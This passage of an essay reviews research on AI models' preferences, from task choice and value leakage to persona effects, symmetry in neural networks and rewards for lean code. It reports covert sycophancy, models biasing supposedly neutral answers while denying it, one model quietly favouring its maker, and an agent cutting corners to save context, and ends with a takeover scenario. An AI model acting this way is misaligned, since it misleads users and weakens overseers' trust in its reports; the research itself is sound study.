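But the tedious lists also differ from the metaphor task in that every item has a right answer. A model that gets each conversion right 99 percent of the time will get a whole list of 80 right about 45 percent of the time, but a list of 160 only about 20 percent. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes, or to please a grader that checks for them, would therefore pick the short list even if it found nothing tedious. An experimenter could separate the two explanations with a dull task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word 100 times, and a creative task with strict rules, such as writing sentences without the letter E.

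### Which questions models choose to answer

In the second experiment, models chose between questions in the style of the website Quora. The researchers picked 180 real ones, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They then added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they had models write essays on topics of their own choosing, then used Llama 3.3 70B to write a casual question that might have prompted each essay. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special.

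The leisure questions ranked highest in nearly every model's preferences, followed by requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting. Requests for ethical judgments and for product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models.

Wang and colleagues express the strength of these preferences in Elo points, the unit used to rate chess players. Only the gap between two scores matters. If one question scores d points more than another, the model picks it with probability

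P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If two questions have the same score, the model picks each half the time. If their scores differ by 400 points, it picks the higher-scoring one ten times out of eleven. A model's best-liked and least-liked categories were typically over 600 points apart, so it would pick a question from the best-liked category about 97 times out of 100.

The researchers also estimated the effect of each of 15 features of a question, holding the others constant. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to four of their averages across models.

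| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| It is obscene | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| A good answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |

The effects of harm and helpfulness are what one would expect from the way companies train their models, but the avoidance of unwelcome truths is more interesting. Today's models rarely flatter users openly, but given the choice, they avoid questions where honesty would disappoint the user. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, and suggest that companies have trained models out of open flattery but only hidden the underlying tendency.

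If that history is right, this is the closest thing in the study to a leftover preference, and training did produce it, by rewarding answers that pleased people. Nobody has checked the history by comparing successive versions of one company's model. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the models that labelled the questions agreed only moderately about which truths were uncomfortable.

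The third experiment used work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark drawn from real occupations. Models chose between tasks from nine sectors and began work, and the researchers cut them off without warning after 300 tokens. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest, with retail and finance also unpopular. No obvious feature of training explains a dislike of real estate. However, each sector had only 20 tasks, and the models may have been avoiding something else that the 20 real estate tasks had in common.

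### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues also had each model write 20 essays on any subject and in any form. Another model labelled the tone of all 400 essays and called 336 of them contemplative. The next most common labels were whimsical, with 19, and lyrical, with 17. Memory was the most common theme, followed by attention. Other themes included silence, stillness and aimlessness.

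The models had less in common when given "free time" with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets and run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weaker models got confused by the tools and gave up early.

The preference for leisure questions may come from the bias towards probable text that McCoy and colleagues found in earlier models. The questions were taken from essays that models wrote without any guidance, so their ideal answers are the text that models are most likely to produce. A model might choose a question because its answer is the most natural one to write. The preference for leisure and the contemplative essays would then be results of the same tendency.

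### What "emergent" means here

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Besides the aversion to tedium, they cite models' preference for reflecting on abstract topics over helping someone with a computer problem, even though companies train models intensively on code. They describe such preferences as private, roughly as a person's tastes are, since a fondness for writing about stillness, for example, doesn't serve or threaten users.

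Their argument is strongest as a claim about intentions, since it is very unlikely that any company set out to make its models avoid real estate. But training can reward things that nobody meant to reward, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Outsiders know little about most companies' graders, so "no obvious root in training" often means only that outsiders can't see the root.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had no base models to compare with, so they can't tell which preferences come from pretraining and which from later stages. They also had no human participants, so they can't say how far the preferences differ from people's. All the questions were in English. Models may have recognised the experiments as tests, although the researchers think this matters less than usual because the "right" choice is hard to guess.

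### Consistency and capability

Another well-known study in this field relied mainly on stated preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and many times over. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

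P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this describes a model's choices well, they behave as if a single ranking lay behind them.

A simpler check is to count cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1 percent of triples in the largest. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices that models had to carry out. On the Quora-style questions, capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.67. On work tasks, the correlation fell to −0.25, too small to distinguish from chance, once the researchers left out models with a strong position bias.

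Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in language models, and report some disturbing ones, including models that valued themselves above some humans. Consistent answers are necessary to support that claim but not sufficient. Someone who has memorised a wine guide can rank a thousand wines consistently without wanting to drink any of them. Similarly, a more capable model can better predict which outcomes people consider good and what they expect an assistant to say, and either ability would make its answers more consistent.

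The hot-mess study, which found that longer reasoning made models' mistakes more haphazard, is compatible with this trend. A model could choose consistently between two short descriptions and still act erratically over a long chain of actions, which is a much harder task.

### Preferences that tilt answers

Stronger evidence would be a preference that affects a model's behavior when nobody has asked about its preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model's values bias an answer that the user wanted to be neutral.

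In one test, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a certain threshold will send money to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Other prompts swap the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt mentions no donations, so an unbiased model's estimates should send money to the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

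Many models didn't admit to the influence. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first arrived at 54 million spots. It then revised its assumptions to get 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. Qwen models were often open about aiming for the good cause.

Wanting money to go to good causes is hardly an odd value, and developers train models to care about doing good. A bias towards the model's own maker is less welcome. When a user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, the user was choosing between an interesting job and a duller one with better pay, and asked for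 relevant research. Claude Fable 5 sometimes mentioned a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful. It did so in 50 percent of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the bias likely comes from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, which discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its business. The constitution also tells Claude not to favour Anthropic's interests when helping people, so the bias is probably an unintended result of the training, although anyone who had read the document could have guessed its direction.

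The test most relevant to odd tastes used 100 weekend activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles. Models first scored each activity from 0 to 100. In a separate conversation, a user asked them to pick one of two activities completely at random. When GPT-5.5 had no tools, the correlation between its score for an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.82.

The researchers then gave the models a clock that returned the time to a millionth of a second. A model could have used the clock fairly by deciding in advance that an even last digit meant the first option. GPT-5.5 checked the clock every time but often decided what the digits meant only after seeing them, and the correlation was still 0.53. The correlation fell to 0.14 with a tool that flipped a coin.

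Here a model continues to act on its preference despite the user's explicit request, and often finds another way to do so when the experimenters supply a fair method. This suggests a preference rather than a verbal tic. The preference is weak, though, because using a coin nearly eliminated it, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned at maximum length. It may also be instrumental. Models disliked activities that were risky, costly or controversial, so GPT-5.5 may have been trying to choose what was best for the group. How much it liked an activity generally predicted its choices better than its judgement of the user's welfare did, but the two were too closely related for Betley and colleagues to rule out that explanation.

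### Preferences that don't motivate

People usually work harder for something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether AI models do too. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality or 60 giant pandas, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers had left out of the fitting.

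The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For half the entries, this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and for the other half one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

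| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a real effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist or translator against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance, and it held in all 28 combinations of model and task. The models could evidently write better when the prompt called for it, so they weren't already doing their best. Their work was no better when it could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are no evidence that a model desires those outcomes.

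This is a serious problem for strong readings of *Utility Engineering*. Some of the oddest preferences in the literature are of the kind that failed the test. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. It is good news if such rankings don't affect what models do outside a questionnaire.

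The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models like some kinds of work more than others, because it offered rewards in the world and no choice of task. A model could also have doubted that a sponsor would really save a thousand people because of an essay. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* similarly noted that it is hard to make an essay task realistic when lives are at stake. But the models produced worse work for harmful causes in the same implausible competition, so they did take some of the promised outcomes into account. Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because later training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the result suggests that trained aversions affect behaviour more readily than untrained likings.

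Other tests of whether preferences predict behaviour have had mixed results. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama, Souly and colleagues found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict how they would play economic games. The comparison covered only the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently over how much money the models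 won for themselves.

A study of medical decisions shows how much a model's apparent preferences can depend on the prompt. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models patients' details and asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely an illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they inferred how much weight each model gave to each kind of mistake. For example, if deferring is not an option, a doctor who thinks a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeds 20 percent.

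The best-fitting penalties for mistakes and for deferring accounted for between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues put the model's own probability estimate into the prompt, that rose to between 85 and 100 percent, but the penalties also changed, and the models acted as if deferring carried a larger one. An agent with settled values shouldn't weigh mistakes differently because it has been reminded of its own estimate. The models also described their priorities poorly, and the penalties they reported when asked in general terms matched only 24 to 58 percent of their decisions.

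### Whose preferences they are

If a model's preferences belong to the character it plays, they should change when the character does. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among thousands of tasks, then looked for a direction in its internal activity that predicted those utilities. When they added this direction to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when they did the reverse.

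When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, its choices correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). Yet the direction that Gilg and colleagues had found using only the Assistant still somewhat predicted the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. When they strengthened this direction during open-ended conversation, the evil character became more evil. The direction seems to represent something like "what the present character would want", whatever that character's preferences are.

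The researchers also looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear sign of one. Such preferences might be expected if a single hidden agent were playing every character, so the result supports the persona selection model over this more alarming view, known as the shoggoth. The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from one medium-sized model. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, and the direction didn't carry over to a version of Qwen they had fine-tuned to be sadistic.

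So the tastes Wang and colleagues measured probably belong to the Assistant character, and a prompt could change many of them. They may still matter, because most people interact with the Assistant and companies put it in charge of long tasks.

### How odd the preferences are

A dislike of tedium and a reluctance to tell people what they don't want to hear are both very human traits. Wang and colleagues argue that an aversion to tedium conflicts with the persona view, because companies train models to play a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant wouldn't shirk dull work. But the helpful people in human writing also complain about data entry, so a model that built its Assistant from them would probably pick up their dislike of tedium along with their helpfulness.

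Agreement between models also suggests a common source. The models came from ten different providers, yet for a typical pair, the rankings of the ten question categories had a correlation of 0.79. If each training run had produced its own arbitrary set of drives, the rankings should have differed more. Most models learn from much the same text, and companies use similar methods and sometimes one another's outputs, so the agreement doesn't show which of these is responsible. Agreement was weaker for work tasks, with a correlation of 0.53, and there models tended to agree with others of similar capability.

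The uniformity of the essays is perhaps the least human result. People do write about stillness, but it is hard to imagine a group of people who could write about anything and chose contemplation 84 percent of the time. This is the pattern we would expect from a proxy that began as an ordinary human taste and was exaggerated by training.

These experiments could easily have missed stranger preferences. A forced choice between two human questions can reveal only a preference between such questions, and the researchers scored only features that have names in English. The command-line sessions left more room for surprises, but the favourite activities there were well-known hobbies of programmers.

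### What a base model would show

The best way to settle where the preferences come from would be to compare finished models with their base models. Any preference a base model already shows must come from its pretraining text. Since a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, an experimenter would have to write a document in which somebody is about to choose between two lists of words to sort, A and B, stop just before the choice, and read off the probability of each. Marks and colleagues did something similar with their coin and found that the base model had no preference between dice and poison.

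Indifference in the base model would be ambiguous, however, because a base model continues many different characters:

P(short list) = Σ P(character) × P(short list | character).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of the characters a base model plays are bored office workers, who choose to sort a short list over a long one 90 percent of the time, while the rest choose the short list 40 percent of the time. Overall, the base model picks the short list half the time and looks indifferent. If later training then selects the bored office worker, the finished model picks the short list 90 percent of the time, even though that training added no new dislike of tedium. The experimenter should therefore also test particular characters, above all helpful assistants. If no character in the base model disliked sorting as much as the finished model does, later training must have added something.

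Researchers could narrow down the source of a preference by testing open models that have a saved copy from each stage of training. If an aversion to long lists first appeared in supervised fine-tuning, it would probably come from the model that wrote the example answers. If it first appeared during reinforcement learning, and only for tasks with checkable answers, it would look more like learned avoidance of low scores than boredom.

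Even a clear preference in a base model would no longer prove that the preference came from human writing, because recent pretraining text includes a great deal of writing by chatbots. Some of it is presumably contemplative essays about memory and attention. To find out whether models learned their taste for such essays from people or from earlier models, researchers would need a base model trained only on text from before chatbots were common.

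## The two examples tested: symmetry and memory-saving code

Researchers have measured preferences in finished models, but none is a taste for symmetry or for elegant memory use. Both examples can still be treated as hypotheses and checked against related evidence. There is more evidence on symmetry than one might expect, because biologists faced a similar question in the 1990s. For code, some researchers now apply the training pressure that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined.

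### Networks that respond to symmetry

In several species, females prefer males with symmetrical ornaments. One explanation is that stress during growth makes the two sides of a body differ at random, so symmetry is a sign of a healthy mate. Two papers in the same volume of *Nature* in 1994 proposed that the preference could be a by-product of recognising things, even if it doesn't help females choose healthy mates.

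*Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (Bullock and Cliff, 1996) describes in detail a small visual system simulated by Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak. Its retina had 49 cells sensitive to red, green and blue, which fed 15 artificial neurons and then a single yes-or-no output. The network had to distinguish one pattern of 25 coloured squares, the signal, from other patterns. Each pattern appeared in nine positions and four orientations, a quarter turn apart. The simulation made small random changes to the network and the signal in turn, keeping those that improved recognition. The score did not include symmetry, yet the signals that evolved from random starts were bright and strongly symmetrical. One likely reason is that a pattern that looks the same after every quarter turn gives the network only 9 images to recognise instead of 36.

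The other paper, Johnstone's *Female preference for symmetrical males as a by-product of selection* (1994), used simple networks to show that a preference for symmetry is likely to arise even if symmetry is unrelated to a male's quality. According to *Body balance*, a news report from the time on India Environment Portal, Johnstone's network also favoured longer tails. When length and symmetry conflicted, it favoured whichever male had the larger advantage.

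Makin (2016) describes a later experiment that helps to explain these results. Enquist and Johnstone trained a network on patterns that were each lopsided to the left or right but symmetrical on average. If the two sets were similar enough, the network responded more to a symmetrical pattern than to any it had trained on. To see why, suppose a network trains on tails whose left side is 1 centimetre longer or shorter than the right. Its response to a tail with a difference of d centimetres is the sum of two bell curves, one around each example:

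response = e^(−(d − 1)²/8) + e^(−(d + 1)²/8).

A lopsided tail from the training set gets a response of 1.61, while a perfectly even tail gets 1.76 because the two curves overlap in the middle. If the training tails differed by 4 centimetres instead, the even tail would get only 0.27 and the lopsided ones 1.00. So a network can come to respond most to symmetry just by generalising between lopsided examples.

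### What the critics found

Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected that these very small networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals. They thought it unlikely that animals recognise a shifted or rotated pattern the way the models did, and suspected that the preference for symmetry came from how biologists had set up the models.

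Bullock and Cliff found evidence of such an artefact. They ran Enquist and Arak's simulation 20 times and also got symmetrical signals. Then they rotated the patterns in steps of 22.5 degrees instead of 90, because real objects can appear at any angle. The signals now evolved towards a single bold colour, which is symmetrical only because it has no pattern. Even signals that started with perfect left-right symmetry lost their structure. Bullock and Cliff conclude that the networks favoured uniformity, and that the intricate symmetry came from using only four quarter turns.

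This counts against the biological theory but helps Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It suggests that the kind of symmetry a network responds to depends on which changes it had to ignore in training. Human vision has to ignore changes in angle and distance, while a model trained on code has to ignore changes such as renamed variables or reordered independent steps. If the model came to respond most to whatever those changes leave intact, its sense of symmetry might differ from a human's. This is speculation, but it gives "nonhuman symmetry" a definite meaning.

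The simulation also produced something like an arbitrary taste, because a signal's final bold colour depended partly on the random numbers the network started with. A signal that began as solid green could end up solid blue.

The response to symmetry in real brains also seems to be a by-product, though of a different mechanism. Pramod and Arun (2017), in *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, recorded single neurons in a region of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. A neuron's response to a whole object was the sum of its responses to the parts, whether or not the object was symmetrical, and a neuron that responded strongly to a part did so on either side of the object. Suppose a neuron responds +1 to part A and −1 to part B. The symmetrical objects AA and BB then get +2 and −2, while AB and BA both get 0. The responses therefore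 distinguish symmetrical objects from one another better than asymmetrical ones, without any machinery devoted to symmetry.

### Why simple things turn up so often

Symmetry can also become common when nothing responds to it. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey that types at random on a keyboard with M keys has a 1 in M^1,000 chance of producing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey can produce "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character program, which has a 1 in M^21 chance. Genes direct development somewhat as a program directs a computer, so random mutations should produce forms with short descriptions far more often than others. Symmetrical forms have short descriptions because their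 parts repeat.

The theory puts a ceiling on how often a random input produces a form p:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b),

where K(p) approximates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b depend on the system. If a is 1, each additional 10 bits of description lower the ceiling by a factor of about 1,000.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea by simulating the evolution of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles, and the simulation treated all of them as equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical shapes made up about 30 percent of the outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possibilities. Natural protein complexes show a similar bias. Johnston and colleagues say the bias may be weak for traits that depend on very many genes.

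Neural networks have a related tendency called simplicity bias, which *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines as favouring simpler hypotheses over more complex ones that fit the data equally well. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn relationships among a few inputs before more complicated ones. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes an experiment in which untrained networks with random parameters tended to compute simple functions. According to Johnston and colleagues, gradient descent reaches these common, simple functions about as often as random sampling does. But the bias isn't universal, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites a study that failed to find it.

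Simplicity bias therefore makes some sets of drives easier for training to reach than others, an effect the earlier formula wrote as w(D). It favours a crude taste, such as "more symmetry", over one with hundreds of exceptions, but it doesn't favour symmetry over other crude tastes. It also gives no reason to expect 200 strange wants at once.

A simple rule inside a network also may not produce simple outputs. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports that language models favour sentences with deeply nested grammar. A model from 2019 gave such sentences 1.40 times the probability of plain ones, and a model from 2023 gave them 1.50 times. In a controlled experiment, models trained on equal amounts of simple and complex sentences still gave the complex ones higher probability, so the paper attributes the bias to the learning process. If that is right, a model can pick up a stylistic bias that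 was absent from its training text and that its developers did not choose, though giving a sentence a high probability is very different from wanting to write it.

### Producing, responding and wanting

To want symmetry, a system would have to choose actions because they lead to more of it, and give up something else to get it. A shape made of tiles can be symmetrical without responding to anything. Enquist and Arak's network responds to symmetry but can't act to produce it. Johnstone's network comes a little closer, since it weighs symmetry against tail length, but it doesn't plan. A female bird does act on her response, by choosing a mate.

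A model's response to a feature could become a want in a similar way if the model used that response to choose between plans. Suppose a model scores its own draft designs with an internal recogniser that responds most strongly to symmetrical layouts. The model would then favour symmetry, even in designs unlike any from its training. A grader with such a quirk could also train this preference into another model, much as females' mating preferences shape males' ornaments.

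Symmetrical products are poor evidence that their maker wants symmetry. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that symmetry often arises because the constraints on a problem are simple. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes would probably stack them in a regular grid, since that wastes no space, and an observer might conclude that it valued symmetry. The observer could test this by offering the AI an uneven stack with room for one more cube.

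### Rewards for lean code

For the taste in code, the training pressure is easy to find. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained a small language model to improve programs. The model received a problem, usually with an existing program and its measured performance, and an instruction such as to make the program memory-efficient. It earned reward for following the format, for passing the tests and for using less of the chosen resource:

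efficiency reward = tanh((old use − new use) / old use).

Cutting a program's memory use from 100 megabytes to 40 brings a reward of 0.54, while raising it to 200 brings a penalty of 0.76. On average, the original model's programs used less memory than 13 percent of human solutions. After reinforcement learning, and with ten rounds of revision, the figure was 48 percent.

The training didn't make the model's programs reliably memory-efficient. After eight rounds of revision, 7 percent of them used less memory than every human solution, up from 0.3 percent for the original model. But 10 percent used more than every human solution, also up from 0.3 percent. This is partly, but not entirely, because many more of the programs passed the tests. Du and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's wider exploration of possible solutions. A general preference for low memory use should have made such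 high-memory programs rarer.

Du and colleagues also told the model what to save, so it may mainly have learned to follow that instruction. Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, used a reward that comes closer to the imagined case. The model writes several programs for a problem. Among those that pass every test, the one that uses the least memory sets a target, O*, and a passing program that uses O earns an extra

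memory reward = e^(−|O − O*|).

If three passing programs use 10, 11 and 14 units of memory, they earn rewards of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. The program that uses the least memory in the group always earns the most, however much memory is free, whereas a fixed limit stops mattering once a program is under it. This reward therefore seems more likely to teach a general standard than a trick for staying under a limit.

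Training for speed is more common, but it is difficult. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* that adding running time to the reward barely made programs faster. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so random delays of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program scored higher. The researchers then built slower tests, timed programs on separate machines and redesigned the reward. With these changes, 30.9 percent of their largest model's programs were both correct and at least as fast as the top 30 percent of human solutions, compared with 13.7 percent after ordinary training for correctness.

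This makes an accidental instinct for efficiency somewhat less likely. Ordinary coding tests mostly reward correct answers, and even researchers who set out to teach speed had trouble doing so. But deliberate rewards for efficiency are becoming more common. *RLPF* (2026) describes another reward for fast programs, and *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents on reward per unit of time. The second paper's only limit on memory is a cap of 16 gigabytes per program, so its agents are under little pressure to use less than that.

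### What models write when nobody asks for thrift

In Du and colleagues' tests, models without such training showed no special tendency to save memory. Programs by OpenAI's o4-mini used less memory than 53 percent of human solutions, and the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 50 percent. Their programs were about as economical as a typical person's, though both models are now old.

Models' choice of programming language also suggests that they don't care about elegant memory use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to start projects such as a low-latency trading platform, without specifying a language. Programmers usually prefer C, C++ or Rust for this kind of work, since they run faster and give more control over memory. Python was the most common choice in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project,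 and no model used Rust.

The same models also overused familiar libraries (collections of ready-made code). NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in at least one response for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The main prompt told models to use an outside library, but other versions of the prompt gave similar results.

These tendencies look more like habits than values. When Twist and colleagues asked the models which language would be best for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of 40 cases. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 13 models, which often preferred one style of code in a description and the opposite style in the code itself. The more consistent models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped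 the order of the options.

The preference for a few libraries also seems to depend on the setting. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to software projects. The agents used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries, and added a new one to a project in only 1.3 percent of cases. An existing project probably settles many choices that an agent starting from scratch would make by habit.

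Some quirks of style are more stable. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports that models differ consistently in the length, structure and naming of their code, even on the same task. In Java, programmers conventionally write names like totalCount, but DeepSeek and Qwen models used Python-style names like total_count more often than Claude and ChatGPT did. The habit may be left over from training on Python code, although the study doesn't trace its source.

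A short program can use a lot of memory, and whether models even prefer short code depends on what one measures. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that functions written by models are about half as long as those written by humans. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that models' answers to common programming tasks are about three times as long as people's answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The human answers there were often fragments, while the models added functions and error handling.

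The closest example in a real model of saving memory needlessly involved the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of its context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its work and hurried to finish. Fortune (2025) reports that it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with ample room left. In those cases, it did the task less well to save space that wasn't scarce.

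But the model appears to have believed that it was short of room. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that Cognition addressed this by enabling a million-token window. The model was therefore probably saving space only as a means to another goal.

### A proposed experiment

An experiment could test this directly for memory-saving code. What follows is a proposal. It would start with four copies of one open model and train them by reinforcement learning on the same programming problems, with different rewards:

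- **Hidden thrift.** The reward favours correct programs that use little memory, and the prompt never mentions memory.
- **Stated thrift.** The reward is the same, but the prompt asks for low memory use.
- **Hidden waste.** The reward favours correct programs that use a lot of memory.
- **Control.** The reward depends only on correctness.

The problems would need correct solutions that differ widely in memory use, and the experimenter would have to check that each copy had learned what its reward favoured. Training would then continue with rewards for correctness alone, and every program would have far more memory than it needs. Half of each group would train on problems where programs that use little memory fail more often, and the other half on problems where memory use doesn't affect correctness. Based on the arithmetic of persistence, the tendency to save memory should fade in the first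 half and might last in the second.

At intervals, the experimenter would measure how much success each model gives up to save memory. Simply counting frugal programs wouldn't be enough, because a model might write them only because it had become bad at writing anything else. Instead, the model would choose between two finished programs, one frugal and one lavish, after seeing how often each passes its tests. If s is a program's pass rate, one could fit

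log-odds of choosing the frugal program = a + b × (s of frugal − s of lavish).

The model's break-even gap is then a / b, the loss in pass rate at which it chooses each program half the time. Suppose a is 1.2 and b is 20. The model picks the frugal program 77 percent of the time when both are equally reliable, half the time when the frugal one passes 6 percentage points less often, and 31 percent of the time when the gap is 10 points. The AI in the opening example, which had an extra 0.1 of utility for frugality, would have a break-even gap of 10 points. With 1,000 choices at each gap, the share of frugal choices would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Each reward would need several training runs, because habits vary by chance from run to run.

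To rule out instrumental reasons, the prompt would say that memory is free and that nobody measures it. Some copies would also train on documents about graders who like programs that use memory lavishly, adapting a method from Højmark and colleagues' study. Further tests would use unfamiliar programming languages and non-coding tasks, such as planning a warehouse with more shelves than anyone needs.

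| View | Expected result after the memory reward ends |
|---|---|
| Leftover values | A positive price for thrift and a negative one for waste, both of which carry over to new kinds of task |
| Personas | A lasting price for hidden thrift, along with other traits of a frugal programmer; much less for waste |
| Reward-seeking | A price that follows whatever the model believes graders like |
| Habits only | Frugal code on problems like those in training, but a price near zero in open choices and new settings |

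The copies rewarded for wasting memory matter most for the claim that AI values will be alien. In human writing, many programmers take pride in using little memory, but hardly any want to use as much as possible. If a preference for wasting memory formed as easily as one for saving it, lasted as long and reduced the number of correct answers by as much, learning from human text would only weakly constrain the values a model can develop.

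## What can be predicted about the values of advanced AI

An experiment like that could show whether one small model keeps one taste. For far more capable systems, the larger questions are which tastes a system will have and whether, if it were powerful enough to act on them, those tastes would leave room for what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is nearly hopeless to predict the tastes but easy to predict that they would leave no room for people.

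It may be possible to predict that an AI won't have a particular set of final values without being able to predict which values it will have. Similarly, in a lottery with a million tickets, you have almost no chance of naming the winner, but you can say that any one ticket will lose and be wrong only once in a million draws. The comparison assumes that every outcome is equally likely, however, and learning from human text may make human-like tastes more likely.

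### What a lover of symmetry would do with people

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about symmetry. They argue that it wouldn't need to spare us for our symmetrical bodies or the wheels our factories make, because it could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical and build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than our civilisation does. Even if its notion of symmetry ranked humans highly, the people alive today wouldn't be the best specimens. It could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies wherever took the fewest resources. Farmers similarly bred chickens for eggs and meat, and some modern chickens have breasts so large that they can't walk.

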